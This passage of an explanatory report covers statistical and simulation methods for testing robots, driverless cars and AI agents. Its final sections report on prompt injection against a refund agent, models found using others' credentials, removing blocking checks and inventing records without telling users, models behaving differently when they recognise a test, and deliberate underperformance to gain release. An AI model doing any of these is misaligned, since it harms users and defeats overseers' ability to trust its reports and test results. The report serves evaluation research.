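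Liu and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, have since developed a new version that models human error directly. Each simulated driver occasionally overlooks one of the six nearest vehicles, and the team adjusts how often this happens until the types of crash match local statistics. The simulated drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 times for real drivers in Michigan.

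In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this traffic to test a newer version of Autoware on about 3,500 simulated laps of an urban track. They estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Unreported minor collisions between human drivers can't explain the difference, because Kalra and Paddock estimate that the true number of crashes is only about twice the number in official figures.

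One crash every 330 miles isn't rare, however, and ordinary simulated driving could have measured that rate. The result is therefore stronger evidence about Autoware than about how well the method works on very safe cars. The figure also leaves out mistakes in perception, because the team gave the software the true positions of other vehicles instead of making it detect them. The team tested only daytime driving in fair weather. The simulated drivers match the way people crash into each other, but people may make different mistakes around a driverless car that brakes unexpectedly.

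The laps also helped the team find bugs. In one small roundabout, the car froze whenever another vehicle edged in at a particular position. The developers fixed the problem after the team reported it.

Researchers have since applied the idea outside driving. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use it mainly to choose training scenarios for walking robots and robot arms. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate how often language models produce outputs as rare as one in a billion.

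### Splitting a run into stages

Splitting methods leave the conditions at their natural frequencies. They need a measure of how close a run has come to failure, such as the distance between a robot's arm and a worker's head. The tester sets a series of levels of this measure, saves the state of every simulated run that reaches the next level, and starts many new runs from those saved states.

Suppose the team starts 1,000 simulated handovers, and in 20 of them the arm comes within 60 cm of the worker's head. It starts 1,000 continuations from those 20 states, and 25 of them come within 30 cm. It starts another 1,000 from those 25, and 20 end in contact. The estimated probability of contact is the product of the three fractions:

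0.02 × 0.025 × 0.02 = 0.00001

The estimated probability of contact is therefore 1 in 100,000 per run, based on 3,000 partial runs. Ordinary simulation would take 100,000 runs, on average, to produce a single contact. With counts of only 20 to 25 at each stage, the estimate could easily be a third too high or too low. The true uncertainty is larger because the 1,000 second-stage runs continue from only 20 starting points.

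This version, with a fixed number of runs per stage, is called Fixed Effort. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) also describes RESTART, which merges the copies when they fall back below a level. How well either method works depends strongly on where the tester puts the levels. If the levels are too far apart, hardly any runs reach the next one, and if they are too close together, the tester wastes runs on tiny steps.

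Like falsification, splitting doesn't help with failures that come without warning, such as the NaN bug. It also doesn't help if the starting conditions determine the outcome. Copies of a run that began on a dry floor will all have a dry floor, so they can't reveal the wet-floor failure. Copies also need some randomness to diverge. Finally, engineers can't copy a real robot halfway through a handover.

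Splitting estimates can be erratic even on a mathematical test problem. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) compares methods on an event with a true probability of 4.8 in a million. Two splitting methods gave estimates of 5.5 and 3.4 in a million, each with a standard deviation larger than the estimate itself. The paper's own importance-sampling method came within 1% of the true value. On two events with probabilities of a few in 1,000, the splitting methods' scatter was only 5 to 8%. Although the comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, it is a reason to repeat any splitting estimate several times before relying on it.

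### Counting earlier evidence

The rule of three uses only the results of the new trials, but the team may also have a million clean simulated handovers and two years of experience with an earlier model. Bayesian methods combine such evidence with the new trials. The team expresses its beliefs about the failure rate before the new trials as a probability distribution, called the prior, and each clean trial shifts the distribution towards lower rates.

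In one common family of priors, the probability that the failure rate exceeds x is (1 − x)ᵇ, where the team chooses b. After n clean trials, that probability becomes (1 − x)ᵇ⁺ⁿ, so the 95% limit is about 3/(b + n). The earlier evidence counts as b extra clean trials. Setting b = 1 makes every failure rate equally likely at first and gives practically the same result as the rule of three. With b = 200,000, the team needs 100,000 real handovers instead of 300,000.

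The method also estimates how likely the robot is to meet its target given everything the team knows, which is what a warehouse manager would ask. The rule of three gives only the chance that a robot that misses its target would have passed the test.

One objection is that someone has to choose b, and the trials themselves can't show which value is right. If the team counts each of its million simulated handovers as a fifth of a real one, b is 200,000. A sceptic who counts each as a fiftieth gets 20,000 and asks for 280,000 real handovers. If the simulator can't reproduce the way a wet box slips, even a billion simulated runs without a failure would be no evidence about slipping. Evidence from an earlier model has a similar weakness if the team has retrained the policy since.

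A prior can also decide the result by excluding possible failure rates. Suppose the team is 90% sure that the robot fails once in a million handovers, and thinks that otherwise it fails once in 10,000. After 30,000 clean handovers, the probability of the worse rate drops from 10% to 0.6%. This apparent proof of safety, from a tenth of the usual testing, depends on the prior having ruled out every rate in between. A robot that failed once in 50,000 handovers would fail twice as often as the target allows and still have a 55% chance of completing those 30,000 without a failure.

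A more cautious approach is to state only the part of the prior that the team can defend and assume the worst about the rest. Suppose the team claims only to be 90% sure that the rate is at most one in a million. If that is wrong, the worst case is a rate just above the target of 1 in 100,000, because that takes the most clean trials to rule out. After 30,000 clean handovers, the probability that the robot misses its target is then 7.8% instead of 0.6%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 83,000 clean handovers in total. That is still less than a third of 300,000, but the reduction depends entirely on the 90% figure, which the team would have to justify.

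## Checking that simulated results hold on the real machine

The larger the sim-to-real gap, the fewer real handovers each simulated one can replace. The warehouse team can't measure that gap in simulation alone, so it has to run some of the same tests on the real robot and compare the results.

### Where the gap comes from

*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) surveys the causes of differences between simulation and reality. Contact is one of the worst. When a real gripper closes on a cardboard box, the cardboard gives a little, and the friction changes once the box starts to slide. To save computing time, simulators typically treat the gripper and the box as rigid bodies that touch at a few points, so a box that would slip in a real gripper may stay put in simulation.

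Sensor noise is another cause. Many simulators add random errors of a fixed typical size to each reading, but real errors depend on temperature, light and surfaces, and they tend to persist from one reading to the next. Suppose the warehouse robot's distance readings are off by about 1 cm. If the errors are independent, averaging 25 readings reduces the error to about 2 mm. If shiny tape on the box causes the same 1 cm error every time, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the robot will be less accurate than it was in simulation.

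Simulated motors usually respond at once, and simulated messages arrive on time. A real arm moving at 0.45 metres per second travels 4.5 cm during a 0.1-second delay that the simulator left out. Simpler rendering programs also leave out lens flare and the distortion caused by camera movement. Simulated people mostly follow set paths with a few basic reactions, so a simulated worker who always waits for the gripper to open can't show what happens when a real worker pulls early. Mistakes in connecting a policy to a simulator also make the results less reliable, and may explain RoboGate's zeros.

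Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a policy does in simulation and on the real machine. If the simulated walls are the wrong colour, there is a reality gap, but a policy that ignores their colour will do equally well in both. Testers mostly care about the performance gap. Because it depends on the policy, a simulator that predicted a policy's real performance well may predict it badly after the policy is retrained. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), which covers simulated rain in driverless car tests, asks whether the gap can be measured and whether it changes the test's conclusion. Regulators want similar evidence before they accept simulated results.

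To find out why simulated and real results differ, *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending the same sequence of commands to the simulated and real robot arms. If the arms move differently, the simulator's physics is wrong. Engineers can then compare camera images and other sensor readings from matching scenes. The scoring can also cause a difference. For example, a simulator might count a plug as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though a real plug would fall out.

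### Why extreme conditions are the hardest to simulate

Engineers tune a simulator with recordings from the real robot, and most of those recordings come from ordinary work. A simulator tuned on 3 kg boxes at 18 °C has to extrapolate to 15 kg boxes at 5 °C.

Approximations that work in ordinary conditions can also fail in extreme ones. For instance, few simulators model the battery. A real battery's voltage drops under a heavy load, by an amount that depends on its temperature and age. The lower voltage reduces the force that the motors can produce. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, this matters most when a robot works at the limit of its performance. The warehouse team would not notice the omission when testing with a light box and a warm, new battery, but the simulated arm might lift a 15 kg box that the real arm would drop when its battery is cold and old.

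A simulator can match the real robot in every ordinary test and still be wrong about the extreme ones. This is a problem because testers use simulation largely for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to test on the real robot.

### Scoring a simulator

Researchers usually check a simulator with paired runs, running the same policy in the same scene on the real robot and in simulation. They do this for several policies and compare the real and simulated success rates. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of rates follow a straight line, where 1 means a perfect fit and 0 means no linear relation.

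Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, added a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For policies with real success rates R₁ to R_N,

MMRV = (1/N) × [v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N]

where vᵢ is the largest difference |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| between policy i and any policy j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, or zero if there is none. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 30% of real runs. If the simulator swaps the top two, the violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the MMRV is 0.07. If it swaps the bottom two, they are 0, 0.4 and 0.4, and the MMRV is 0.27. An ordinary rank correlation would give both simulators the same score, although the second mistake is more serious, because the two policies it swaps differ by 40 points in real runs instead of 10.

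Neither measure shows whether the simulated success rates match the real ones. A simulator that gave those three policies 40%, 35% and 15% would have a perfect correlation of 1 and a perfect MMRV of 0. That is good enough for choosing between policies, but a warehouse manager couldn't use it to predict how often the robot will drop a box.

Matching averages can also hide disagreement about individual tests. If a policy succeeds in 70% of scenes both in simulation and in reality, the two results could differ in as many as 60% of the scenes. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the gap between simulation and reality can change whether an individual test passes or fails. It adds that some simulators give different results when testers repeat the same run, which makes the gap harder to measure.

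### From SIMPLER to scanned rooms

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, an early set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on data from real robots. They made the simulation resemble the real laboratory without trying to copy it exactly. They replayed recorded commands in simulation and adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it moved like the real one. Then they placed a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and recoloured the objects and the arm to match photographs.

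Simulated and real results agreed well over about 1,500 runs on two types of robot. For six policies tested on one of the robots across three groups of tasks, the average Pearson correlation was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056. The six included one policy from the start of its training and another from 15% of the way through, and such large differences in skill are easy to detect in simulation.

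The simulated arm's appearance strongly affected the results. A policy called Octo-Base never succeeded with the arm's original colours, but succeeded in 29% of runs with one of the corrected versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. To check this on the real arm, the researchers covered it in gift wrap. Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's, so the simulator had correctly predicted a weakness that nobody had tested on the real robot.

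According to *PolaRiS*, SIMPLER no longer predicts the results of recent policies well, and its pasted backgrounds don't work for a camera that moves with the robot's wrist. PolaRiS instead uses software to turn a two- to five-minute video of a real room into a 3D scene that looks right from any angle, and a conventional physics simulator to handle contact. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 across six rooms, with 20 real runs per policy in each room. The lowest correlation for any room was 0.81.

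However, the PolaRiS researchers first had to train every policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes. Without this training, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies. PolaRiS therefore tests a slightly retrained version of the policy on the real robot. That is fine for comparing research policies but awkward for assurance, where the evidence should come from the exact version that will be deployed.

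### Video models as simulators

A world model is a neural network trained on recordings to act as a simulator. It takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the cycle repeats. To add an object to the scene, testers can edit the first image instead of building a 3D model.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team checked a simulator's predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The team made the simulator by giving Veo 2, a general video generator, further training on robot recordings. It then used the simulator to test eight versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA) for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds,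 and people watched the generated video and judged whether the robot had succeeded. In ordinary scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted success rates that were too low.

The team also edited the scenes to add a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up, then rebuilt those scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The real trials matched this, with an MMRV of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.86, though with so few kinds of change the correlation could partly be luck. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a familiar banana.

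Safety testing is the most attractive use of generated video because the tests can't injure anyone. In one simulated test, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and its gripper touched a person's hand on the way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team repeated both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. This shows that the simulator can find real dangers, but the team doesn't report how many it would miss.

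Small objects and contact remain difficult for the video model, and in one video a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. PolaRiS tested an openly available video model that had similar problems and ranked policies badly, with an MMRV of 0.22.

Newer papers report even closer agreement on rankings. *RoboWorld* (2026) reran RoboArena's tests in a learned simulator, and its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. This took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six policies, each tested in 90 matched sessions. In that test, the simulator received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of movements, so the policy apparently never had to react to a generated image. This makes the task easier, because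 errors in the images can't affect the policy's movements.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) compared generated runs with reference runs and found that simulation models with good correlations could still misrepresent which failures happened and when. The models also often understated how much a change of scene near the failure boundary would reduce success. This error is especially serious for someone trying to find the point where a robot starts to drop boxes.

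*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines learned simulators that are too optimistic about actions that fail, probably in part because robot recordings contain many more successes than failures. Adding new failures to the training data reduced this optimism by 12.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the simulator's ratings of actions that succeed. A more pessimistic simulator isn't much use unless it can distinguish actions that succeed from actions that fail.

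Simulators can err in either direction. Veo's predictions were too low, but both simulators in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made the tasks look easier than they were, though that comparison used only five real runs for each task and policy. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), which draws on 324,000 generated runs labelled by people, recommends judging these simulators on long runs and unfamiliar scenes rather than on the quality of short clips.

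The driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) has a world model that can generate a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. Waymo calls such events "almost impossible to capture at scale in reality", so there is little real data to check the simulated results against. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026) argues that the gap between such a simulator and reality cannot be measured, because the simulator generates futures that nobody has recorded. This is true of the tornado but not of all generated scenes, since the Gemini team measured the gap for its edited scenes by physically building them.

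### Recreating a real drone flight

Testers can also start from one real run and adjust the simulation until it matches. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from the Università della Svizzera italiana, does this for drones. A real drone had flown itself around a cargo container in an empty car park. A search program called Surrealist placed an obstacle in a simulator, flew a simulated drone past it and compared the path with the real flight log. It then repeatedly moved, resized or rotated the obstacle, keeping the changes that brought the simulated path closer to the real one.

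The error was the Fréchet distance between the simulated and real flight paths, roughly the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path and a dog along the other without either turning back. From one starting position, the search reduced the error from 6.87 to 1.14 metres on average. From another, the error fell from 2.25 to 1.05 metres. By a second measure of similarity, the simulated flights were almost as close to the real one as repeated runs of the same simulation were to each other, so there was little room for further improvement.

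The ten repetitions of the search produced very similar flight paths but didn't all end with the same obstacle, so different obstacles can evidently produce nearly the same path. The search may also have compensated for an error in the simulated drone by distorting the obstacle, in which case the match might not hold if the speed or wind changed.

MazraehKhatiri then used the same program to search for dangerous scenes. The program started from a simulated flight that passed a building safely, added a second obstacle, and moved that obstacle to bring the drone as close to a collision as possible. In the resulting scenes, the drone crashed in 25% of runs on average and came within 1.5 metres of an obstacle in 84%. This search ran only in simulation and didn't start from the car-park flight. The dissertation therefore shows that a simulator can reproduce a real flight and that a search can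 find simulated crashes, but it doesn't show that a real drone would crash in the same places.

The Swiss company ANYbotics also trialled a version of Surrealist for six months on its four-legged inspection robot. The tool found faults in the navigation software that manual tests had missed, and the company made it a required check before each release. Finding faults is useful even with an imperfect simulator, because engineers can examine each fault before they act on it.

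### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

If a simulator is consistently too optimistic, a team can measure by how much and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, describe a way to do this. The team runs many scenes in simulation, picks some of them at random and repeats those on the real robot. Then

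corrected rate = simulated mean + mean of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a pair's score is the real result minus the simulated one. The score is therefore −1 if only the simulated robot succeeds, +1 if only the real robot succeeds, and 0 if the two results agree.

Suppose the warehouse team runs 1,000 simulated handovers, and 90% succeed. The team also runs 50 pairs, in which the simulated robot succeeds 43 times. The table shows two possible outcomes.

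| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 33 | 39 |
| Only the simulated robot succeeds | 10 | 4 |
| Only the real robot succeeds | 2 | 0 |
| Both fail | 5 | 7 |
| Mean of (real − simulated) | −16 points | −8 points |
| Real trials alone | 70% ± 13 points | 78% ± 11 points |
| Corrected rate | 74% ± 13 points | 82% ± 8 points |

The corrected rate is 4 points above the real one in both cases because the formula adjusts for the difficulty of the paired scenes. Those scenes were probably a little harder than average, since the simulated robot succeeded in 86% of them, compared with 90% overall.

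The range around the corrected rate is

± 1.96 × √(variance of the differences/50 + variance of the simulated results/1,000)

With many disagreements, the differences vary about as much as the real results (a variance of 0.214 against 0.210), so the 1,000 simulated runs don't narrow the range. With few disagreements, the variance of the differences is only 0.074, against 0.172 for the real results, and the team would need about 110 real trials to get an equally narrow range without the simulator. These ranges are approximate, and the ± 8 is probably optimistic because it depends on four disagreements. Badithela and colleagues use a stricter calculation that remains valid for small samples.

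Even unlimited simulated runs would shrink the range in the better case only from 7.7 to 7.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 pairs. The team should therefore test some pairs first, and run thousands of simulations only if the differences within pairs vary less than the real results.

Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm with about 120 objects, mostly toy food and kitchen items. They photographed each object and made a 3D model of it for the simulator. They tested whether one policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate could move other things. With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulations, the range was 14% narrower than with real trials alone. To get the same precision without the simulator, they would have needed about a third more real trials.

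Results from a second policy, a version of π0, show that the benefit is fragile. When the objects started from any of four positions, the correlation between paired results was 0.59, and the method saved about 20% of the real trials. When the researchers left out one position, which was harder than the others both in simulation and in reality, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the benefit disappeared. The simulator evidently predicted which positions were hard but not which objects the arm would drop.

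*X4Val* (2026) applies a related approach to a block-stacking task, using 5,000 simulated runs to reduce the uncertainty in an estimate from at most 100 real ones. This worked even though the simulated runs came from a different policy, trained in the simulator. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the paired correction to delicate manipulation, with simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

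### When the correction doesn't carry over

The formula works only for conditions like those in the pairs. Suppose the warehouse floor is wet in 2% of handovers and the team picks its 50 pairs at random. On average, one pair will have a wet floor, but there is a 36% chance that none will. If none do, the correction of −8 points describes the simulator's error only on dry floors.

Suppose the simulator predicts 90% success on wet floors, but the real robot manages only 50% because the simulated boxes don't slip. Subtracting the 8-point correction gives 82%, which is still 32 points too high. The team wouldn't notice this error in its overall success rate, because wet floors account for only 2% of handovers and the average would change by less than one point. The corrected simulator would be useful for predicting how many boxes the robot delivers in a month, but not for deciding whether to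 run it after rain.

Such errors probably grow near the limits, because batteries, friction and delays depart further from the simulator's assumptions there. *WorldFailBench* found that learned simulators understate the effect of changes close to the failure boundary. A correction learned from easy scenes is therefore likely to be too small there.

The remedy is to run paired simulated and real trials in each extreme condition that matters and calculate a correction for each condition. For future work, Badithela and colleagues suggest concentrating the real trials where the simulator seems least accurate. The warehouse team would need about four hours to run fifty handovers on a wet floor, with a force rig in place of the worker. If nobody can stage a condition safely, there are no real trials to compare with the simulated ones, so testers can only guess the size of the simulator's error.

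The method can't rule out rare failures, even in ordinary conditions. If all 50 pairs agree, then by the rule of three the real robot could still fail in up to 6% of the scenes where the simulated one succeeds. To support its target of one dangerous contact in 100,000 handovers, the team would need about 300,000 pairs without such a disagreement, which is as many real handovers as it would need without a simulator.

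Simulated failures are much easier to check than simulated successes. If a search finds that a robot arm hits a worker who reaches in from the left, engineers can stage that scene with a dummy and see whether the real arm hits it. But they can't confirm a million collision-free simulated handovers by staging any single scene.

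## Testing language models and software agents

Testers of a software agent can run exactly the program that customers will use, because it has no friction or battery to simulate. They still have to imitate everything around it, such as the customers, the databases and any other agents it works with.

### Normal and extreme conditions without a body

The ODD of the online shop's refund agent might cover requests in English for refunds of up to £200 on orders from the past year. The agent has two tools, an order database and a payment system. The table gives invented examples of situations the agent could face.

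| Condition | Normal | Extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's intent | wants a refund that is due | hides instructions to the agent in an attachment |
| Length | one short email | 80 emails over three months |
| Clarity | gives an order number | "same problem as last time, with the blue one" |
| Stakes | £15 for a mug | £4,000 for a wedding order |
| Tools | the database answers in a second | the database times out or returns last week's data |

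Five conditions with two levels each make only 32 combinations, and a software test takes minutes and can run on many computers at once. A team can therefore try every combination many times, which the warehouse team could not do. Writing realistic examples is harder. The refund agent should ask a question or pass the request to a person in situations where a robot would stop.

### Replaying real conversations

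Past conversations contain ordinary conditions in roughly the right proportions. *How we measure alignment* describes how OpenAI's researchers take past conversations without identifying details and let a new model continue from the same point.

Agents complicate this because their actions affect what happens next. If the old refund agent looked up the order and the new one looks up the delivery address, the log contains no response to the new lookup. For coding agents, OpenAI has a second language model write the tool responses, based on the recorded ones and a snapshot of the project's files. The second model is in effect a simulator, and it can contradict itself. In the refund case, such a model might report an order as delivered and two steps later as cancelled.

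Replay also covers only the requests people made to the older system. If the shop raises the limit to £5,000, its old logs will contain few attempts to cheat it out of that much.

### Red-teaming

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail. A red-teamer testing a shop's software agent might pose as the shop's manager, or hide an instruction in an invoice to refund every order on the account. Security researchers call the hidden instruction a prompt injection. The security company Gray Swan measured how often prompt injections succeed against different models. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even 2.3% may be too high for an agent that handles money, because attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would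 have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

OpenAI also uses auditor agents for this work. The agents change the task or its surroundings, watch what the model does and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. When researchers confirm a finding that the existing tests missed, they turn it into a fixed test for later models. As with automatic searches for robot failures, the number of failures found doesn't measure how often the model fails.

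### Repeating the same task

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so an agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next when given the same request. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore uses two measures. Pass^1 is the success rate averaged over all runs. Pass^n is the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds in all n runs.

Suppose two refund agents both have a success rate of 90%. Agent A always succeeds on nine types of request and always fails on the tenth. Agent B fails one time in ten on every type. Pass^5, the share of requests handled correctly in all five runs, is 90% for A and 59% for B. A is much easier to deploy safely because the shop can remove the tenth type from the ODD and send those requests to a person, whereas restricting the request types would not lower B's failure rate.

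Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer service tasks, including refunds, from one called τ-bench. They ran each task five times and calculated

consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at that task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A useless agent can therefore be perfectly consistent, so the figure needs a success rate beside it. Five runs also make the score slightly generous. An agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five coin tosses never come out exactly even.

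Consistency was low for all the models, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task. Overall reliability includes consistency, robustness and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts success. Over 24 months of releases, it rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy improved much more. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors, so the measured levels may be out of date.

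τ-bench originally had 50 tasks of the kind the team used, but 24 of them had faults such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous request. An agent that solved one of these tasks correctly could be marked wrong and also look overconfident.

### Rewording requests and breaking tools

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes robustness to attacks, failing infrastructure, changes in the operating environment and reworded instructions. Rabanser and colleagues tested all of these except attacks. They wrote five paraphrases of each request, renamed data fields, changed date formats, and injected faults such as failed logins and tool errors with a probability of 20%. They scored robustness by dividing the success rate under each change by the ordinary success rate, with a maximum score of 1.

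Most models scored close to 1 with broken tools and changed formats. Paraphrases lowered scores more, by amounts that varied widely between models. Unlike the robot policies in LIBERO-PRO, a refund agent can't ignore the words of a request, so its testers need to try many wordings of each one.

The good results with broken tools are only partly reassuring, because an agent can often get past a brief, random fault by trying again. Retrying a payment that timed out is correct if the request never arrived, but wrong if the payment went through and only the confirmation was lost. Testers should inject both faults and then check the account balance rather than rely on the agent's report. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation that Rabanser and colleagues found on τ-bench, though they relied on another language model to spot violations.

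They leave safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the serious damage done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps every measure separate. It recommends setting minimum acceptable results before testing begins, and doing more runs where results vary or mistakes are costly.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

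After its release, a model may answer billions of queries a day, but a typical test has hundreds or thousands. By the rule of three, 1,000 harmless answers show only that the rate of harmful ones is probably below 0.3%. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each query by measuring how close the model came to a harmful answer.

The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one randomly generated answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refuses every time in a test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. Testers can find this out without generating a million answers. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so they can calculate the probability of one particular harmful answer directly.

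Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. To predict it, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many kinds of data, the share of queries that score above ψ follows a simple rule once ψ is high enough:

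ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b

Here a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. The team fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n and converting back to probabilities gives a power law:

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−c), where c = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 100 million and the top 0.1% at least 1 in a million. Between n = 100 and n = 1,000, −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 18.4 to 13.8. Under the power law, it should fall by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in n. The worst query should then have a probability of about 1 in 32,000 at 10,000 queries and about 1 in 2,400 at 100,000 queries. The developer therefore has a reason to expect a harmful answer, even though nobody has seen one yet.

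To check such forecasts, the team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all seeking instructions for making it. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the result for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment.

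The new method's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average, a factor of more than 3,000. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error because they make a model look safer than it is.

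The probability of one exact answer is also a poor measure of harm, since the same instructions can be worded in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the team generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would produce such answers more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, because they needed real results to check their forecasts against. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by six orders of magnitude. They expect the method to work at that scale but have not shown that it does. A forecast based on ten queries also depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test, and it holds only if deployment queries resemble the test queries. Attackers who learn from each refusal will send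 different ones. Red-teamers can look for such queries, but Jones and colleagues note that they can also find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice.

### When a model recognises a test

The forecast also depends on the model answering a query the same way in a test as in real use. Nearly every other method for turning test results into a claim about deployment also depends on this. Importance sampling can correct for conditions that come up more often in a test than in real use, but not for a system that behaves differently because it is being tested.

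Evaluation awareness, or test awareness, is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines advanced models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

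A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't always behave differently, and when it does, it may behave better or worse. OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in logs of real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of the test runs and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones.

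Success seems to depend heavily on what the model's reasoning identifies as the aim of the test. The model succeeded 61.3% of the time when its reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it identified the aim as resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it treated the warning as an attack. OpenAI found that the models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, although the test cases only approximately matched the real ones and six models is a small sample. Like SIMPLER's robot scenes, the test was more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often one would fail.

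In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in a situation that tempted it to cheat. When peralice added a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a low cheating rate in an obvious test would be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in real use.

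Developers don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its results. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the results make the model look better or worse than it is. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's risk report also considers the possibility that a model might do badly on purpose, hiding a dangerous ability so that it is more likely to be released.

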